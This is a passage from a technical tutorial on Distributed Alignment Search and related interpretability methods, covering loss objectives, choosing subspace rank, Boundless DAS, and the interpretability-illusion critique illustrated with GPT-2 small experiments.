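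A search for the identity of *w* within the subspace for "*w* equals *x*" scored only 50 to 51%. Geiger and colleagues took this to mean that the network had encoded an abstract relation instead of the objects. But the low score was almost certain, since a search of the whole first layer for the identity of *w* also scored only 49 to 52%. The two failures support their reading, but only by giving evidence against identities encoded in a linear subspace.

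### What the training objective rewards

DAS usually uses cross-entropy loss, but the same patch can be trained with a different loss. To compare losses, take a pair of inputs for which the logit difference between two answers is −3 on the base input and 2 on the source input, so that the total effect *T* is 5. Suppose the model can give only these two answers. One patch has an effect of 5, which reproduces the source run's logit difference, and another has an effect of 8.

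| Objective | What it rewards | Loss at effect 5 | Loss at effect 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A higher probability of the predicted answer | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| Logit difference | A larger effect, without limit | −5 | −8 |
| Squared error | An effect equal to *T* | 0 | 9 |
| CDAS | The same output probabilities as in the source run | 0 | 0.032 |

Cross-entropy and the logit difference score the patch that overshoots the source run better than the one that matches it, while the other two score the matching patch better. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy, the squared error and CDAS at the last state before the output. With the squared error, the result was a median of 3.0% from *T*. With CDAS, the median result was 0.91 to 1.06 times *T*, depending on the model. With cross-entropy, the result was usually well above *T*.

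Lowering the logit of the base's answer also does little to reduce cross-entropy when that answer is already improbable, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit equals the answer's probability. In one set of grammatical tasks, the base's answer was always "ever", and the models gave it a median probability of 0.003 to 0.006. Most of the largest effect that a single direction could have came from lowering this logit, which hardly reduced the loss, so the directions trained with cross-entropy stayed below that maximum.

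An objective with a target value can determine the size of the effect without determining the direction. In the AND network, patching along either 20° or 45° gives the output 0.08 for the pair with source (1, 1), so a squared error with 0.08 as its target couldn't distinguish the direction of the first bit from the direction the output depends on. As with cross-entropy, other pairs are needed to distinguish them.

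Concept DAS (CDAS) compares the patched run's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the source run. The main term in its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the answer's tokens. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) motivates this with the prompt "New York is in the country of". "The U.S.", "the United States" and "America" are all correct, but ordinary DAS rewards only the one the researcher chose as the label. Matching the source run's probabilities preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to these answers.

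This works only when the source run gives the answer the patched run should give. Suppose the base is a multiple-choice question with choices A to D and correct answer C, and the source is the same question with choices E to H and correct answer F, in second place. If the variable is the position of the answer, patching it should produce B. The source run gives B a low probability because B isn't among its choices, so it provides almost no training signal. A squared error aimed at *T* would have a similar problem. Cross-entropy can use any answer the causal model predicts.

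Bao tested this on the MIB benchmark with Gemma-2-2B and compared CDAS with published scores for DAS. The figures are averages over all layers:

| Task and variable | CDAS | DAS | Whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MCQA), answer letter | 89% | 95% | 61% |
| Multiple choice (MCQA), answer position | 63% | 77% | 44% |
| Multiple choice (ARC), answer letter | 93% | 88% | 63% |
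| Multiple choice (ARC), answer position | 42% | 76% | 43% |
| Two-digit addition, carry | 27% | 31% | 29% |

CDAS comes close to or exceeds DAS when the variable is the answer, but falls behind when it is the position. Neither method has much success with the carry, where DAS scores only two points above whole-state patching. Bao now describes CDAS as a method for steering models, not for locating variables inside a computation.

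### Several sources

If the causal model has two variables, DAS can give each its own block of rotated coordinates and fill each block from a different source:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(\Pi_0 R h_b + \Pi_1 R h_{s_1} + \Pi_2 R h_{s_2}\big).$$

Here $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ each keep the coordinates of one variable and set all others to zero, and $\Pi_0$ keeps the remaining coordinates. In the AND network, suppose the base is (0, 0), the first bit comes from (1, 0), and the second comes from (0, 1). The answer for all three inputs is "false", but the patched state is the one for (1, 1), so the network should answer "true".

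A swap with two sources tests whether the two subspaces can be set independently. If both bits depended partly on the same direction, setting that direction from one source would disturb the other bit. Geiger and colleagues trained their alignments for two-variable causal models on a mix of examples, some swapping both variables and some swapping only one.

### Aligning two networks

Model Alignment Search, which Grant introduced, takes the source state from a different network. Each network *i* has its own matrix $Q_i$, a rotation multiplied by a scale factor, and the patch is

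$$h_i' = Q_i^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\big),$$

where *D* selects the shared coordinates. With two networks, training averages the loss over four kinds of swap, two between the networks and one within each. The swaps within a network encourage the method to keep unused activity out of the shared coordinates. Grant reports the IIA of whichever kind of swap does worst.

An older method, model stitching, trains a linear map that turns one network's state into a complete replacement for the other's. Comparing five networks in both directions takes 20 such maps, whereas Model Alignment Search needs five matrices. Stitching is also an easier test to pass, because one working state for each behaviour is enough, whereas a patched subspace has to work with whatever the target network holds in its other dimensions. Grant compared the methods on recurrent networks that receive up to 20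 items and then must produce the same number of responses. Stitching worked almost perfectly at rank 2, while DAS and Model Alignment Search could compress the behaviour to about four of the 128 dimensions.

The method can reveal differences that measures based on correlation miss. The hidden states of the recurrent networks and small transformers were fairly similar by two such measures, but swaps between them worked poorly. Earlier work had found that these transformers recompute the count from previous tokens at each step, so replacing the state at one token doesn't reset the count. Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic models matched the source's behaviour better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. The non-toxic models showed no significant difference of this kind.

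### How the search can fail

With too few training pairs, DAS can find a subspace that works only on those pairs, in which case the score is high on them and low on new pairs. If both scores are low, the optimisation may have stopped too early, or perhaps no subspace of that size at that site carries the variable.

When a search fails, it can be hard to tell whether it overfitted or never worked, as with the search for the carry in four-digit addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* fitted a full rotation of the 4,096-dimensional state, a matrix with millions of free entries. The study compared three random starts on a separate tuning set, where the selected subspaces scored only 3.1% and 9.4% in the two versions of the model. Unlucky test pairs alone therefore don't explain the low scores on the final test. The score on the training pairs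 would help to distinguish overfitting from a search that never worked.

For single directions at the last state before the output, the random start usually matters little. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained each direction from three random starts with cross-entropy. The median absolute cosine between the resulting directions was 0.979 after one pass over the training pairs and 0.995 after ten, where 1 means the same direction up to sign. In Pythia-160m, however, one run on a sentiment task lagged far behind the other two after the first pass, and the average effect reached its maximum only after ten passes. A researcher who trained once and stopped early could have concluded that the effect was weak.

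Larger subspaces are harder to optimise, and one search in the entailment experiment missed a better solution. When Geiger and colleagues searched all 768 dimensions of layer 9 for a 128-dimensional subspace carrying a word's identity, the best of three runs scored 93%. They then searched only within the 256-dimensional entailment subspace and found a 128-dimensional subspace that scored 98%. The first search could have found the same subspace, so its lower score was due to poor optimisation, not a limit of the network.

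A high score can also come from the wrong causal model. The entailment variable scored 100%, although its subspace appears to hold two words. In the equality network with 32 neurons, a causal model that represents only "*w* equals *x*" scored 99% with 16 dimensions, as high as the model with both relations. The simpler model is incomplete because it leaves the other relation to an unspecified later step.

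DAS can raise the IIA even when the network has learned nothing, if the network is large enough. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. It couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a larger layer gives the search more random structure to choose from.

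## Choosing the number of dimensions

PCA orders directions but doesn't determine how many to keep, and DAS requires choosing the number of dimensions, *k*, in advance. Researchers can set a share of the variance to keep, compute the participation ratio, compare the components with noise, plot the effect of patching against rank, or learn the number together with the subspace. For the same activations, these rules can give numbers as different as 2 and 11. It helps to first work out the minimum number of dimensions the variable could occupy.

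### The shape of the variable sets a floor

A variable with two values needs only one dimension, because two points always lie on a line. Three values, such as the pronouns "he", "she" and "they", need at most two. A cyclic variable such as the month needs two if the network arranges its values in a circle.

Suppose the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 5, with January at (5, 0) and April at (0, 5). Patching only the first coordinate from April into January gives (0, 0), which is equally far from every month. Patching only the second gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle and halfway between the directions of February and March. We have to patch both coordinates to get April. A probe could still tell the months apart using one dimension, as it could with the four corners of the square.

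A helix combines a line with a circle and needs three dimensions. A network could store the number *a* as

$$\big(ca,\; r\cos(2\pi a/10),\; r\sin(2\pi a/10)\big),$$

where *c* and *r* set the scale of the line and the circle. The numbers 3 and 13 have the same position on the circle but differ along the line. The numbers 23 and 24 may be close along the line, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle. Removing the circle would make the last digit hard to read, and removing the line would leave only the last digit. Each further circle, with a different period, adds up to two dimensions.

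Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a helix that represents numbers in three language models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. It combines a linear component with a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. That makes nine functions of the number, but the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the helix takes up eight dimensions. Their interventions indicate that the models use the helix for addition and subtraction. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies a related task, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct must infer from examples which constant to add. It traces the task to three attention heads with six-dimensional subspaces, where four dimensions track the last digit and two track the size of the number.

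These lower bounds assume a particular shape. A network could instead give each month its own direction, perpendicular to the others, in which case the twelve averages would span eleven dimensions after centring. A real network might combine the two arrangements.

### A share of the variance

The most common rule keeps the smallest number of components that together hold a chosen share *θ* of the variance:

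$$k = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \ge \theta\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, and $\theta$ is usually between 90% and 99.9%. The rule takes almost no computation and works with the singular values of any matrix, including a matrix of class averages or a cross-covariance.

The circle of months can show how much depends on *θ*. Suppose each month's average is shifted by 0.5 along its own axis, perpendicular to the circle and to the other eleven axes. The circle contributes a variance of 12.5 in each of two directions. After centring, the shifts contribute 0.25/12, or about 0.021, in each of eleven directions, two of which merge with the circle's components. This gives two components with a variance of 12.52 each and nine with 0.021 each, for a total of 25.23.

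| Rule | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 99% of the between-class variance | 2 |
| 99.5% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 2.03 |
| Exact linear erasure | 11 |

The first two components hold 99.3% of the variance, so any threshold up to that value gives 2. A threshold of 99.9% gives 10, because dropping one of the small components loses 0.08% of the variance, while dropping two would lose 0.17%. Erasure needs all eleven components, the *k* − 1 bound for twelve classes, because it has to make the twelve averages identical.

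Which of these numbers is right depends on what later layers use, and the activations alone don't show that. If later layers use only the circle, two dimensions are enough for patching. If they use only the offsets, patching the plane of the circle has no effect, and the subspace needs eleven dimensions. The offsets are large enough to use when there is little noise. With the circle removed, the averages of any two months are still 0.71 apart. If individual activations scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, a classifier can still identify the month almost without error.

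The five-dimensional subspace chosen at a threshold of 99.5% is also partly arbitrary. The nine small components have the same variance, so sampling noise would determine which three of them the rule keeps. A researcher who repeated the analysis on new data could get five dimensions each time but a different subspace.

The participation ratio avoids choosing a threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

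If *m* components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is *m*. This makes it useful for comparing how spread out the variance is across layers or models. For choosing *k*, it is worse than the share of variance. Both ignore whether the output depends on a component, and squaring gives the large components even more weight. In the earlier example of a state (*x*, *y*) with variances of 100 and 1, the ratio is 101²/10,001, or about 1.02. One dimension, *x*, seems to be enough, but the output doesn't depend on *x*.

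### What a stable count supports

Tang and colleagues applied the share-of-variance rule to a cross-covariance matrix in their study of how Llama-3-8B infers a relation from examples. They computed the cross-covariance between the query token's state at layer 30 and the output vector of the correct answer's first token, and kept the directions that held 98% of the sum of its squared singular values. With 2 to 12 examples in the prompt, they kept 68 to 74 of the 4,096 dimensions, averaging 71. The number didn't consistently rise or fall with more examples.

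They take this narrow range as evidence of a stable low-dimensional bottleneck, while acknowledging that the exact number depends on the estimator and the threshold. What the range does support is that the singular values fall off at a similar rate whatever the number of examples. It gives no reason to prefer 98% to another threshold. Suppose each squared singular value is 95% of the one before. The share left over after *k* directions is then $0.95^k$, and the rule gives these numbers:

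| Threshold | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 90% | 45 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 77 |
| 99% | 90 |

Each number would be just as stable from run to run as the others, yet the largest is twice the smallest.

The count in Llama-3-8B also fell from 69 to 61 as Tang and colleagues enlarged the set used for estimation, then levelled off at 61 or 62. They attribute the higher values to noise in small samples, which adds weak directions that a strict threshold keeps. The levelling off is better evidence than the narrow range across prompt lengths, because it suggests that sampling noise no longer contributes much. But their stability analysis compares only the number of dimensions, which can be stable even when the directions are not, as the month example shows. Measuring the principal angles between subspaces from separate samples would help show whether the directions are stable too.

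The 98% rule seems to keep dimensions for more than the relation. The task has 34 relations, whose averages span at most 33 dimensions after centring, but the rule gave about twice that many. In a second task, Llama-3-8B saw English words paired with translations and had to infer whether to answer in French or Spanish. The choice between two languages could fit in one dimension, but the rule gave 92. This is probably because the cross-covariance involves the answer tokens, so the subspace also includes directions that distinguish one answer word from another.

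Tang and colleagues also patched the subspaces, so the share of cross-variance can be compared with the effect on the output. They measured how much of the gap between the corrupted and clean prompts each patch closed. In the translation task, the corrupted prompt was the one with the other language.

| Model and task | Dimensions from the 98% rule | Gap closed by the subspace | Gap closed by the whole state |
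|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, relations | 73 of 4,096 | 78.8% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, relations | 45 of 3,584 | 83.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, French or Spanish | 92 of 4,096 | 40.5% | 72.0% |

With the same threshold, the subspace reproduced between 56% and 84% of the effect of whole-state patching. The share of cross-variance that a subspace captures therefore can't be used as a measure of how much of the effect it reproduces.

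The choice of directions matters. In a test that swapped one relation for another, patching the learned subspace produced the new relation's answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same rank, 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task and 2.5% without any patch. The remaining dimensions also carry some of the effect. Tang and colleagues took the change caused by the examples and added only the part outside the 73 dimensions to a run without examples. Accuracy rose from 39% with one example to 58% with twelve. Adding only the part inside the subspace gave 51% with one example and about 66% with twelve. The 73 dimensions therefore carry much of the effect, but the results don't establish that 73 is the smallest number that would work or that these dimensions carry all of the effect.

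### Thresholds from noise

Another approach keeps every component that is larger than noise would produce. Random-matrix theory gives a formula for the simplest case. If *n* states consist of independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of *d* dimensions, and both *n* and *d* are large, the largest variance along any principal component is close to

$$\sigma^2\big(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\big)^2.$$

With 1,024 states of 4,096 dimensions, this limit is $\sigma^2(1+2)^2 = 9\sigma^2$, so a component can have nine times the average variance even when the data contain no structure. With 16,384 states, the limit falls to $2.25\sigma^2$. Researchers who use this rule keep only the components whose variance is above the limit.

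The formula assumes that noise is equally large in all directions, which fits a residual stream poorly because a few coordinates take huge values. Shuffling the labels requires weaker assumptions because it preserves the distribution of the activations and removes only their link to the labels. To test a matrix of class averages, one shuffles the labels, recomputes the averages and their components, and repeats this several hundred times. The *i*-th component counts as real if its variance exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the *i*-th variance across the shuffles.

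A threshold of this kind depends on the sample size and can miss a variable that the model uses. In the example with 25 unmatched inputs per class, the sampling noise along *x* was larger than the true difference along *y*. Shuffled labels would often produce differences as large as the real one, so the rule would return zero dimensions. With 10,000 inputs per class, it would return one. As the sample grows, weaker components pass the test, so the number of dimensions tends to rise. In the experiment of Tang and colleagues, which used a fixed share as the threshold, the number fell as the sample grew.

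Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, use shuffling to choose the rank of a subspace that several layers share. Their main task is a reverse dictionary. The prompt contains up to 48 pairs of a description and a word, such as "dried grape" and "raisin", followed by a new description, and the model has to supply the word. The procedure is as follows:

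1. For each layer *ℓ* in a chosen range, collect the last token's state for every description as the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$.
2. Compute the sum
$$S = \sum_\ell X_\ell\,(X_\ell^\top X_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} X_\ell^\top,$$
where the small constant *λ* keeps the inverse stable. An eigenvector of *S* is a pattern of values over the descriptions. Its eigenvalue is large if linear functions of the states can reproduce that pattern in many layers.
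3. Shuffle the rows of each $X_\ell$ separately, so that the same row no longer belongs to the same description in different layers. Recompute the eigenvalues, and repeat this 500 times.
4. Count the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the original data that exceed $q_i$, the 95th percentile of the *i*-th eigenvalue in the shuffled data:
$$\hat r = \sum_i \mathbb{1}(\lambda_i > q_i).$$

For layers 38 to 79 of Llama-3.1 70B, the median over five runs was 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions (range 1,176 to 1,181). The number of dimensions was 1,245 of 4,096 for Llama-3-8B and 1,537 of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B.

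These numbers are far larger than those of Tang and colleagues, but the variable also has far more possible values. The words come from a database of 1,854 objects, so erasing the information about which object the description refers to could take up to 1,853 dimensions. The method also can't find more shared patterns than there are objects in the database, because *S* has one row per object. Some of the similarity between models may come from this common limit.

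Two rules can disagree about which model has the larger subspace. Xu and colleagues report that the larger models needed more principal components to reach 95% of the variance within a layer, but had fewer dimensions shared across layers by the shuffling test. Both results can hold because a layer can contain a lot of variation that other layers don't share. Whether "larger models use lower-dimensional representations" is true therefore depends on the rule.

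### The effect plotted against rank

A claim about use calls for a rule based on interventions. For each rank *k*, one fits a subspace on training pairs, patches it on held-out pairs, and divides its effect by that of whole-state patching at the same site:

$$F(k) = \frac{E(P_k)}{E(\text{whole state})}.$$

The chosen rank is the smallest *k* at which *F* reaches a level fixed in advance, such as 90%. The denominator of *F* must be clearly above zero. *F* can exceed 1, because a learned subspace can have a larger effect than the whole state.

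We can plot the same kind of curve using interchange intervention accuracy. In Geiger and colleagues' small equality network, the smallest subspace that scores within 5 percentage points of perfect has two dimensions per relation, and the smallest that scores within 1 point has eight. Both numbers are correct for their tolerances, and the curve shows how much accuracy the extra six dimensions add.

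Random subspaces provide a baseline for the curve. The average of the projection $PP^\top$ over all *k*-dimensional subspaces is the same in every direction, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its diagonal entries sum to *k*, so it equals (*k*/*d*)*I*. If the output depends linearly on the state, patching a random subspace therefore has, on average, *k*/*d* of the effect of patching the whole state. This is 1.8% for 73 of 4,096 dimensions but 75% for 1,537 of 2,048, so a larger subspace has a higher baseline to beat. Xu and colleagues found that random subspaces in Qwen2.5-3B often did as well as the selected one or better.

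A larger subspace doesn't always score higher. When the source differs from the base in several variables, each added dimension can bring in information about variables other than the target. In the carry example with the source 2048 + 3007, patching the carry's own subspace would give the predicted answer but patching the whole state would not, so the score must fall somewhere between these two ranks. When the source and base differ only in the target variable, patching the whole state also succeeds, and the score can rise to that level and stay there. Plots of score against rank should therefore include the type of pair used.

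Xu and colleagues made such a plot for Llama-3.1 70B, comparing the selected rank of 1,180 with ranks of 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. They corrupted the descriptions in the examples, the words in the examples, or the query itself, and then patched in the subspace from the clean run. At rank 1,180, patching the best layer recovered 90.9% of the lost log probability for corrupted descriptions, 87.8% for corrupted words and 98.2% for corrupted queries. Recovery grew with each increase in rank, including from 1,180 to 2,048, and always exceeded that of random subspaces of equal size. The effect of removing the subspace also grew with rank.

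Patching thus gives no reason to stop at 1,180 dimensions. Xu and colleagues instead justify that number by the consistency of the relations between objects in the subspace. Up to 1,180 dimensions, these relations were nearly the same from layer to layer, and with 24 examples in the prompt they were also similar for different sets of examples. Both kinds of consistency were much weaker at 2,048 dimensions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the additional dimensions hold information that depends more on the context, though some of it may still be relevant to the task.

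The drop in agreement has another possible explanation. The formula can't define more shared patterns than there are objects, and a rank of 2,048 exceeds the 1,854 objects. At least some of the added directions may therefore have been arbitrary, whatever the model stores. The sweep also includes no rank between 1,180 and 2,048, so the agreement could have started to fall at 1,200 or at 1,900. Testing ranks of 1,400 and 1,700, or using a larger set of objects, would help to decide between the explanations.

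The keep-only test gave a clearer answer than patching. With a rank close to 1,180, keeping only the subspace left performance nearly unchanged at most layers, and 2,048 dimensions did little better. Removing the subspace was less decisive. At the layers where removal did the most damage, the log probability of the correct word fell by slightly more than 1, which divides its probability by about 3. The model could still partly do the task, so the information must also have been present in other directions or recoverable later.

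### Learning the boundary

DAS needs a separate run for each rank, so a full curve for a 4,096-dimensional state would take 4,096 runs. In practice, researchers try a few ranks and may miss the best one. *Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the rank during a single run. It uses a mask with values between 0 and 1, so a coordinate can be partly patched rather than only patched or left alone.

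For one variable, the steps are:

1. Rotate the base and source states with the matrix *R*, as in DAS.
2. Place two movable boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$ along the list of rotated coordinates. The variable occupies the coordinates between them.
3. Give the *i*-th coordinate the mask value
$$M_i = \sigma\Big(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$
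The first factor is close to 1 above the lower boundary, and the second is close to 1 below the upper boundary. The temperature *β* determines how gradual the change is.
4. Mix the two states in these proportions, multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and rotate back:
$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1 - M)\circ Rh_b + M \circ Rh_s\big].$$
5. Run the rest of the network, compute the same loss as in DAS, and adjust both *R* and the boundaries by gradient descent.
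6. Lower *β* gradually from 50 to 0.1 as training proceeds.
7. For the final test, round every mask value to 0 or 1. The number of ones is the rank.

The temperature makes the rank learnable by softening the boundary. Moving $b_2$ from 3.5 to 3.6 then slightly increases the share of the source state in the nearby coordinates, and the loss changes smoothly. With a hard boundary, the same move would change nothing, and gradient descent would get no information about which way to move $b_2$. The table shows the mask for $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 3.5$.

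| *β* | *i* = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At *β* = 50, each of the six coordinates takes about a quarter of its value from the source. At *β* = 0.1, the patch is almost the same as an ordinary rank-3 patch. In a 4,096-dimensional state, the boundary is fairly local even at the initial temperature, because the factor for one boundary falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 220 coordinates.

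The loss has no term for the size of the subspace, so the boundaries move inwards only if the extra coordinates make the predictions worse, for example by bringing in another variable from the source. Keeping a coordinate that later layers ignore doesn't increase the loss. A learned rank is therefore an upper bound on the minimum, like the rank from any other successful search, and may be far above it.

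### From Alpaca to pronouns

The first large test, in 2023, used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given a price range and an amount, Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the amount was within the range and "no" otherwise, and it was correct 85% of the time. *Interpretability at Scale* favours a causal model with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the amount is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. The interchange intervention accuracy of this causal model reached 0.86 at the best site. Two other causal models, based on the midpoint of the range and on the range as a whole, reached 0.70 and 0.72.

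In the successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions. These runs show that a few hundred dimensions were enough, but not that Alpaca needed that many, since a yes-or-no variable could fit in one dimension. The experiments also forced the two variables' subspaces to have equal width, so they could not show whether one variable needed more dimensions than the other. The 5 to 10% range excludes runs in which the boundaries closed completely, leaving no dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* counts these runs as failures to find the variable.

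One can test whether the width alone explains the score by keeping the learned boundaries and replacing the learned rotation with a random one. At one site, this reduced accuracy from 0.83 to 0.53, close to the baseline of about 0.50 for this causal model. Subspaces trained on one price range also worked on a different one, scoring 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second.

A 2026 study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, applies the method to newer models with the same temperature schedule and learning rates. One of its texts introduces a technician as "they" and then a customer as "she", and ends with a sentence about the technician with the pronoun missing. The model could use the technician's pronoun ("they"), the most recent one ("she"), or the one it associates with the occupation ("he"). The study treats these as three separate mechanisms and trains a rotation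 and boundaries for each, on data built to distinguish it from the other two.

In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy on the data isolating each mechanism was 0.70 to 0.89 for the most recent pronoun, 0.52 to 0.93 for the technician's own pronoun and 0.38 to 0.95 for the stereotype. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* doesn't report how many dimensions the boundaries enclosed. Since there are only three pronouns, two dimensions could be enough for each mechanism. The accuracies are compatible with learned subspaces of about that size or with hundreds of dimensions, as in Alpaca.

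Even if the three widths were known, their sum might not be the total number of dimensions. The study tested each rotation on the data for the other mechanisms and found that the rotations for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype tended to succeed and fail together, so it concludes that their subspaces overlap. Two planes that share a line span only three dimensions, so the total for several variables depends on the angles between their subspaces as well as their sizes.

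### Reporting a curve

A single number hides the threshold, the data and the luck of the search. A curve of held-out effect against rank shows all of these, provided that the researcher makes it in a way that doesn't favour one rank. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **State the floor.** Write down the expected shape of the variable and the number of dimensions it needs, such as one for a yes-or-no variable or two for a circle. A selected rank far above the floor suggests that the subspace holds other things too, or that the assumed shape is wrong.
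2. **Split the pairs three ways.** Fit the subspaces on one set, choose the rank and any other settings on a second, and use the third only for the final scores.
3. **Fit a range of ranks.** Ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on cover a wide range with few runs. Add every rank around the floor and around any point where the curve bends. A rank from Boundless DAS or a variance threshold is a good starting point for this finer search.
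4. **Use several seeds at every rank.** Show all the held-out scores, not only the best one. *Interpretability at Scale* reports the best of three seeds because gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution. This is a sound reason when the question is whether a good subspace exists, but the choice of seed then has to use the second set of pairs.
5. **Add the references.** Plot the effect of whole-state patching and of several random subspaces of each rank on the same axes. If the claim is that the model needs the subspace, add a curve for removing it.
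6. **Include the uncertainty.** With 100 independent pairs and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a difference of 1 point between neighbouring ranks is meaningless. With 1,000 pairs it is about 1 point.
7. **Compare the subspaces as well as their ranks.** Measure the principal angles between subspaces from different seeds and from separate halves of the training data. If the rank stays the same and the subspace changes, some of its dimensions are probably interchangeable or irrelevant.
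8. **Repeat with more data.** If the selected rank keeps falling or rising as the training set grows, it is still partly a property of the sample.

Researchers should fix the tolerance before looking at the final scores. They can then conclude that "rank *k* was enough to reproduce 90% of the whole-state effect on these inputs at this site", and report the scores at half and twice that rank alongside. If the curve rises steadily with no bend, as it did in Llama-3.1 70B, the result is the whole curve, because any single rank depends on the chosen tolerance.

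## Subspaces that work through a pathway the model does not use

A learned subspace can change the output on held-out pairs even if the model doesn't use it for the task. Patching along a direction changes the output only if the inputs differ along that direction and the output responds to the change. Makelov and colleagues showed that one part of the direction can supply the difference and another part the response. They call this an interpretability illusion, but several of the researchers who developed DAS dispute both the name and the evidence.

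### A disconnected part and a dormant part

A direction is disconnected if nothing later in the network uses it. Its value may differ a great deal between inputs, but changing it does nothing. A direction is dormant if later layers would respond to a change in its value, but the value hardly varies on the inputs studied. Patching either direction alone has no effect, in the dormant case because the patch barely changes the value.

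Patching along a mixture of the two can have an effect. Let $v_c$ be a disconnected unit vector, let $v_m$ be a dormant one perpendicular to it, and let $v = (v_c + v_m)/\sqrt{2}$. Write $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ for the difference between the source and base states. Since $v_m^\top \Delta$ is zero, patching along *v* adds

$$(v^\top \Delta)\,v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_c^\top \Delta)(v_c + v_m)$$

to the base state. The difference along the disconnected direction sets the size of the change, but half of that difference now appears along the dormant direction, where later layers respond to it. Equal weights give the largest effect. If *v* makes an angle *α* with the disconnected direction, the movement along the dormant one is proportional to cos *α* sin *α*, which peaks at 45°.

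Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that copies its input. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so an input *x* gives the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × *x* + 2 × 0 + 1 × *x* = *x*. The first hidden value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries *x* to the output.

Suppose we now patch from *x*′ = 5 into *x* = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base state (1, 0, 1) has the coordinate 1/√2 along this direction, and the source state (5, 0, 5) has 5/√2. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 4/√2, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

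| Patch from 5 into 1 | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second hidden value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third hidden value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mixed direction has the same effect as the third hidden value, but that value is still 1 in the patched state. The other 4 units of output come from the second hidden value, which is 0 on every real input.

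### The experiment in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in indirect object identification, the task with the sentences about Mary and John. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write the name-order signal at the last position, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it and copy the name that occurs only once. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but appeared to contribute little.

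They used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The test sentences used a new template and new names, objects and places. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name, with the share of answers that switched to the repeated name in brackets. A drop of more than 100% means that the patched model prefers the repeated name on average.

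| Patch | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its readable part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its ignored part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the MLP, the ignored part of the learned direction is the part that the block's output matrix multiplies to zero. Patching this part alone has no effect, but removing it from the direction cuts the direction's effect by more than two thirds. The ignored part has length 0.65 and the readable part has length 0.75, which is close to the equal mixture expected from the argument. The ignored part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the readable part did.

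A larger, 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP's hidden layer behaved in the same way, lowering the logit difference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each basis vector into its readable and ignored parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace these parts span. This subspace contains the original one, but patching it no longer lets a difference along an ignored part move the state along a readable one. The effect fell to 17%. When they did the same with a residual-stream subspace, the effect stayed about the same, going from 190% to 200%.

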